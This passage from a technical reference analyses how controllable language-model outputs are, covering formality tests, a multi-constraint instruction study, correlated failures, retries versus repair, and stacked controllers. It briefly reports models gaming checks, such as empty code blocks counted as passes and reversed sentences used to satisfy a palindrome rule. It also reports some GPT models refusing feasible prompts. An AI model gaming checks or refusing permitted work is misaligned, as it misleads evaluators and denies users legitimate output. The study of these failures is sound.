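In the formality test, the user asked for a story with a random formality between 0 and 1, and a classifier scored the answer. If the score was wrong, the next message gave the requested and actual scores, for up to five turns. Without examples in the first message, none of the three models tested was fully controllable. For Gemma3-4B, the controllable set covered barely half the range after five turns, but it covered the whole range when the first message included five example texts.

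Amo Alonso and Pavone say that no permitted sequence of interventions can reach the values in the uncovered half. The sampling does not support a claim that strong, and Cheng and colleagues say they checked by hand that the requested values were reachable with some input.

The table gives the share of each range that was controllable after five turns, with examples. "Partial" means the set didn't cover the full range.

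| Requested property | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | partial | 100% | 100% |
| Length from 1 to 10 characters | under 80% | under 80% | 80% |
| Average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or odd number | partial | 100% | partial |

Success on one task doesn't predict success on another. Qwen3-4B fully controlled formality but barely controlled average word length. Larger Qwen models, up to 14 billion parameters, controlled more of each attribute's range, but Cheng and colleagues tested no models close in size to the leading ones.

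A model can also miss the requested value of an attribute even when it is able to produce every value. Two image generators covered the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B had to write a story that was 96.31% formal, and it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. After further corrections, it changed the ending to "immediately", then to "without delay", and then back to "at once".

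### Several attributes at the same time

Cheng and colleagues measured one property at a time, so their results don't show whether a single output can have all the properties at once. Of the three endings for the Adams story in the section on reward scores, one was fully accurate and another was fully dramatic, but none was both.

The theory allows for several properties, but the number of samples grows quickly with each one. With ten bins per property, two properties have 100 combinations and three have 1,000. The threshold $p$ also has to fall, because 1,000 combinations can't each have a probability of 5%. If $p$ is set to half the probability each combination would have if all were equally likely, the number of conversations per opening rises from 104 for one property to about 1,500 for two and 19,800 for three.

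When properties are correlated, fewer of these combinations occur, so the real number may be lower. Cheng and colleagues also suggest using coarser categories, such as safe and unsafe. Amo Alonso and Pavone name certifying several correlated attributes jointly as the next step, which nobody has yet done.

### Up to twelve requirements in one prompt

Other studies measure how often models meet a list of requirements without any outside controller. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models prompts with 1 to 12 constraints. A typical prompt asked for a short essay on a topic. The constraints came from 36 types, such as an exact word count, a forbidden letter, or sentences in alphabetical order, and a program checked each one.

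Another program rejected combinations with known conflicts, which made up about 98% of random draws of 12 constraints. It may have missed some conflicts, because the paper's list of blocked pairs omits one clear contradiction: a text can't state its own word count as a numeral and also contain no digits. About 4% of random draws of eight constraints include both requirements.

| Constraints in the prompt | Average share met | All met | Average share met by GPT-5.5 |
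|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 98.4% |
| 8 | 40.7% | 5.7% | 80.2% |
| 12 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 53.0% |

The average share of constraints met fell steadily as constraints were added, to about $72.0\%\times0.922^{k-1}$ for $k$ constraints, while the chance of meeting all of them dropped sharply. That chance fell below half at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, at six for Claude 4.7 Opus, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since then, so these thresholds are probably out of date.

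For GPT-5.5, most of the collapse comes from each constraint becoming harder to meet in a longer list. Vasileva attributes the collapse to multiplication, because many numbers slightly below 1 have a small product. But if GPT-5.5 had met each of eight constraints as reliably as it met a single one, multiplication would give an 88% chance of meeting them all. With its actual rate of 80.2% per constraint, the same calculation gives 17%. This added difficulty is a kind of interference, even if no particular pair of constraints causes it.

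Success also depended on the type of constraint. Averaged over all prompt lengths, models avoided a forbidden word about 90% of the time and included required words about 80% of the time. They met exact word or character counts at most 15% of the time.

### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, meaning that knowing a text breaks one constraint barely helps predict whether it breaks another. The headline figures don't fit this conclusion. With a pass rate of 40.7%, independent failures would leave 0.075% of texts meeting all eight constraints, but 5.7% did, about 75 times as many.

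Much of the discrepancy comes from pooling models with very different average pass rates, which ranged from 12.1% to 80.2% at eight constraints. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, with three-quarters of that coming from GPT-5.5. The observed figure is still nearly four times as high.

Differences in difficulty between constraints don't explain the rest. If each prompt's constraints are drawn at random from the pool, prompts with mostly hard constraints offset those with mostly easy ones, and drawing without repeats makes the predicted rate slightly lower than the simple calculation gives. Rejecting incompatible combinations could group easy constraints together, but the published figures don't show how much.

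So some failures must occur in the same texts. GPT-5.5's results alone, without pooling models, show this. With six constraints, its average pass rate per constraint was 85.8%. If failures were independent, 40% of its texts would meet all six, but at least half did.

The average correlation between two constraints was only 0.067, but small correlations add up across the 28 pairs that eight constraints form. If every pair had that correlation, a standard model for correlated successes (the beta-binomial) would raise the prediction from 1.5% to about 2.7%.

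Another likely cause is that some answers fail completely. Suppose a model fails every constraint half the time, and the other half meets each one independently 80% of the time. Its average pass rate is 40%, but it meets all eight constraints 8.4% of the time. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro showed something like this, refusing about half of the feasible prompts that they failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked its final answer as instructed only 47% of the time, but when it did, it tended to meet all the constraints.

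Vasileva also compares the results with a prediction that assumes independence, but that baseline seems faulty because it shows an excess of 26 percentage points even for prompts with one constraint, where there is nothing to combine.

The only remedy for independent failures is to get the model to meet each constraint more reliably, but failures of the whole answer have simpler remedies, such as a larger limit on output length. With a larger limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at five constraints instead of three.

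### Why retries gained less than editing

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. Asking the model to plan first made no consistent difference. Asking it to check and revise its own answer, or drawing five answers and counting a success if any met every constraint, moved the threshold by one or two constraints.

If five attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability $p$, at least one would succeed with probability $1-(1-p)^5$. For the three models tested, this formula predicted gains of up to 51 to 54 percentage points, but the largest actual gains were 22 to 24. The five answers were almost always different texts, but they tended to fail on the same prompts.

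These gains look small compared with those of the Tampere loop, which brought over 92% of passages to the right reading level. The tasks differ, since that loop had to meet one target range, with a check on the content. But the methods differ too, because a retry discards everything the last draft got right, while an editing loop keeps it and works on what is still wrong.

Suppose a text has ten requirements, and each attempt to meet one succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. The table compares writing new drafts with repairing a draft, where a program finds the failures and a model fixes only those, without breaking anything else.

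| Total passes | Best of several new drafts | One draft with repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 20% | 66% |
| 3 | 29% | 92% |

The last column is optimistic because real edits do break other things. It also assumes that the program finds every failure. When models in the August study revised their own answers, they had to find the errors themselves, and a model that miscounts words while writing may miscount them again while checking. Similarly, in the research-paper experiment in the previous section, checks removed the planted errors only when they ran automatically.

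Programs can already check all 36 constraints, so it would be easy to report each failure to the model and ask it for a repair, but Vasileva didn't test this. A decoder such as Ctrl-G could also enforce some of the constraints. If a text has eight independent requirements, each with a 90% success rate, guaranteeing five of them raises the chance of meeting all eight from 43% to 73%, provided the other three don't get harder to meet.

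### What models do with impossible requests

An exact automaton returns nothing when its rules contradict each other, but a language model usually still returns text. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, tested this with instructions that contradicted themselves, such as a request for an email of exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

When the researchers asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, the better models usually answered correctly. Claude-4.5-Sonnet scored 87.3% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms. But when asked to carry out an instruction with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude-4.5-Sonnet mentioned them to the user most often, in 45% of cases. In 36% it asked for clarification, and in 9% it resolved the conflict itself.

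These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may point out conflicts more often. Given the gap, asking the model about conflicts in a separate step before it starts writing still seems like an easy precaution.

Vasileva looked at which requirement models give up. The study included 444 prompts with a provable contradiction, and the models' choices were quite consistent.

| Contradictory requirements | Met the first | Met the second |
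|---|---|---|
| Include certain words / avoid a letter they contain | 73–100% | 0–7% |
| Use no digits / include numbers or sums as digits | 84–91% | 0–4% |
| Alternate short and long sentences / make each sentence longer (or shorter) than the last | 56% | 7% |

Judging by the first row, a model asked for a story about Adams without the letter "e" would probably break the ban by naming Jefferson. The user might have preferred "the third president". If the controller has information about which requirement matters more, the prompt should include it.

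A refusal doesn't reliably show that a request is impossible either. The GPT models that refused half of their failed prompts mostly refused requests that the study classed as feasible. GPT-5.5 refused only 17% of the feasible prompts it failed, and the Llama models and Grok 4.1 refused less than 1%.

### Controllers inside controllers

Even compatible requirements can cause problems if separate controllers handle them. Suppose one controller adjusts activations at every token to keep the Adams story at a set level of warmth, and a slower one occasionally reads the text and changes that level. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that a correction in a slow loop changes the conditions for every faster loop inside it. The fast controller then has to maintain a level of warmth that changes during generation.

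In this invented example, warmth starts at 0, the user wants 1, and the fast controller closes 20% of the gap at each token. The slow controller checks every three tokens and adds any shortfall to the target.

| Tokens written | Target so far | Warmth | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.51 |
| 6 | 1.51 | 0.99 | 1.52 |
| 9 | 1.52 | 1.25 | 1.27 |

After nine tokens the story is 25% too warm, although warmth would have settled at exactly 1 under the fast controller alone. At its first check, the slow controller changed the target as if the fast controller's correction had failed, but that correction was still in progress. If the check had come after 20 tokens, warmth would have been 0.99 and the target would hardly have changed.

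Control engineers call this arrangement cascade control, and their usual solution is to make the outer loop much slower than the inner one. That is harder with text, because a 300-token story allows only 15 checks if they come every 20 tokens, and the controller can't change earlier sentences unless it also edits them. The delay before the text responds also varies. When LiSeCo switched Gemma from English to Spanish, the text sometimes stayed in English for another sentence and a half.

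Slow loops can also undo each other's edits. An editor that lowers the reading level may split sentences and make the story too long. A length controller then cuts a sentence that contains a date, and a factual controller puts the date back in a longer sentence. Each correction is reasonable given what its controller measures, but the draft may never stop changing. Using a single rule that covers all three measurements to accept or reject edits would stop the cycle, though it might also reject every edit.

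Guarantees don't automatically hold when methods are combined, either. Cheng and colleagues stress that their results hold only for one choice of inputs, openings and measurement. Adding a controller inside the model changes the system they sampled, so someone would have to estimate the reachable set again.

### Why results are hard to compare

Scoring details can change a result as much as a better controller would. In an earlier version of the August study, Vasileva audited 55,962 reported failures and found that about 10% were questionable. Most of these came from models that followed a rule and then added a note about it. For example, a model might write an essay without the letter "j" and then break the rule by explaining that it had avoided "j".

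The study therefore began scoring only the text inside answer markers. This solved the problem with the notes but penalized models that left the markers out. A later check showed that correcting the program for one type of logic puzzle would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on it from 15% to 59%, and the final results include that correction.

The study didn't test the models under equal conditions either. Claude 4.7 Opus could write up to 16,384 tokens, while the other models could write only 4,096. With the smaller limit, Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth instead of second. The study also excluded 340 prompts that Anthropic's safety filter blocked, but counted GPT-5.2's own refusals as failures.

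A model can pass a check without doing the task. In 82.4% of the successful answers to a request for code blocks, the blocks were empty. Another constraint required the sequence of sentence lengths to read the same forwards and backwards. Llama 3.1 405B usually passed by repeating its opening sentences in reverse order. In one example, Claude 4.7 Opus wrote new sentences instead and failed because two pairs of sentences that should have matched in length each differed by one word.

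Whole control systems are even harder to compare, because the ones in this reference use different base models and amounts of computation and define success differently. The results for Ctrl-G show how often a text meets every rule, those for ORBIT show changes in average ratings, and those for the Tampere loop show whether a text is in one target range. Averages for separate requirements don't determine how many texts meet them all. If each of four requirements holds in 80% of texts, anywhere from 20% to 80% of texts could meet all four.

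A fair comparison would give every controller the same base model, prompts and computing budget, count the texts that meet all the requirements, and rate their quality. Vasileva's programs could supply part of such a test. But the study left out tone, coherence and factual accuracy because programs can't reliably check them, and those are the requirements the Adams story is most likely to fail.
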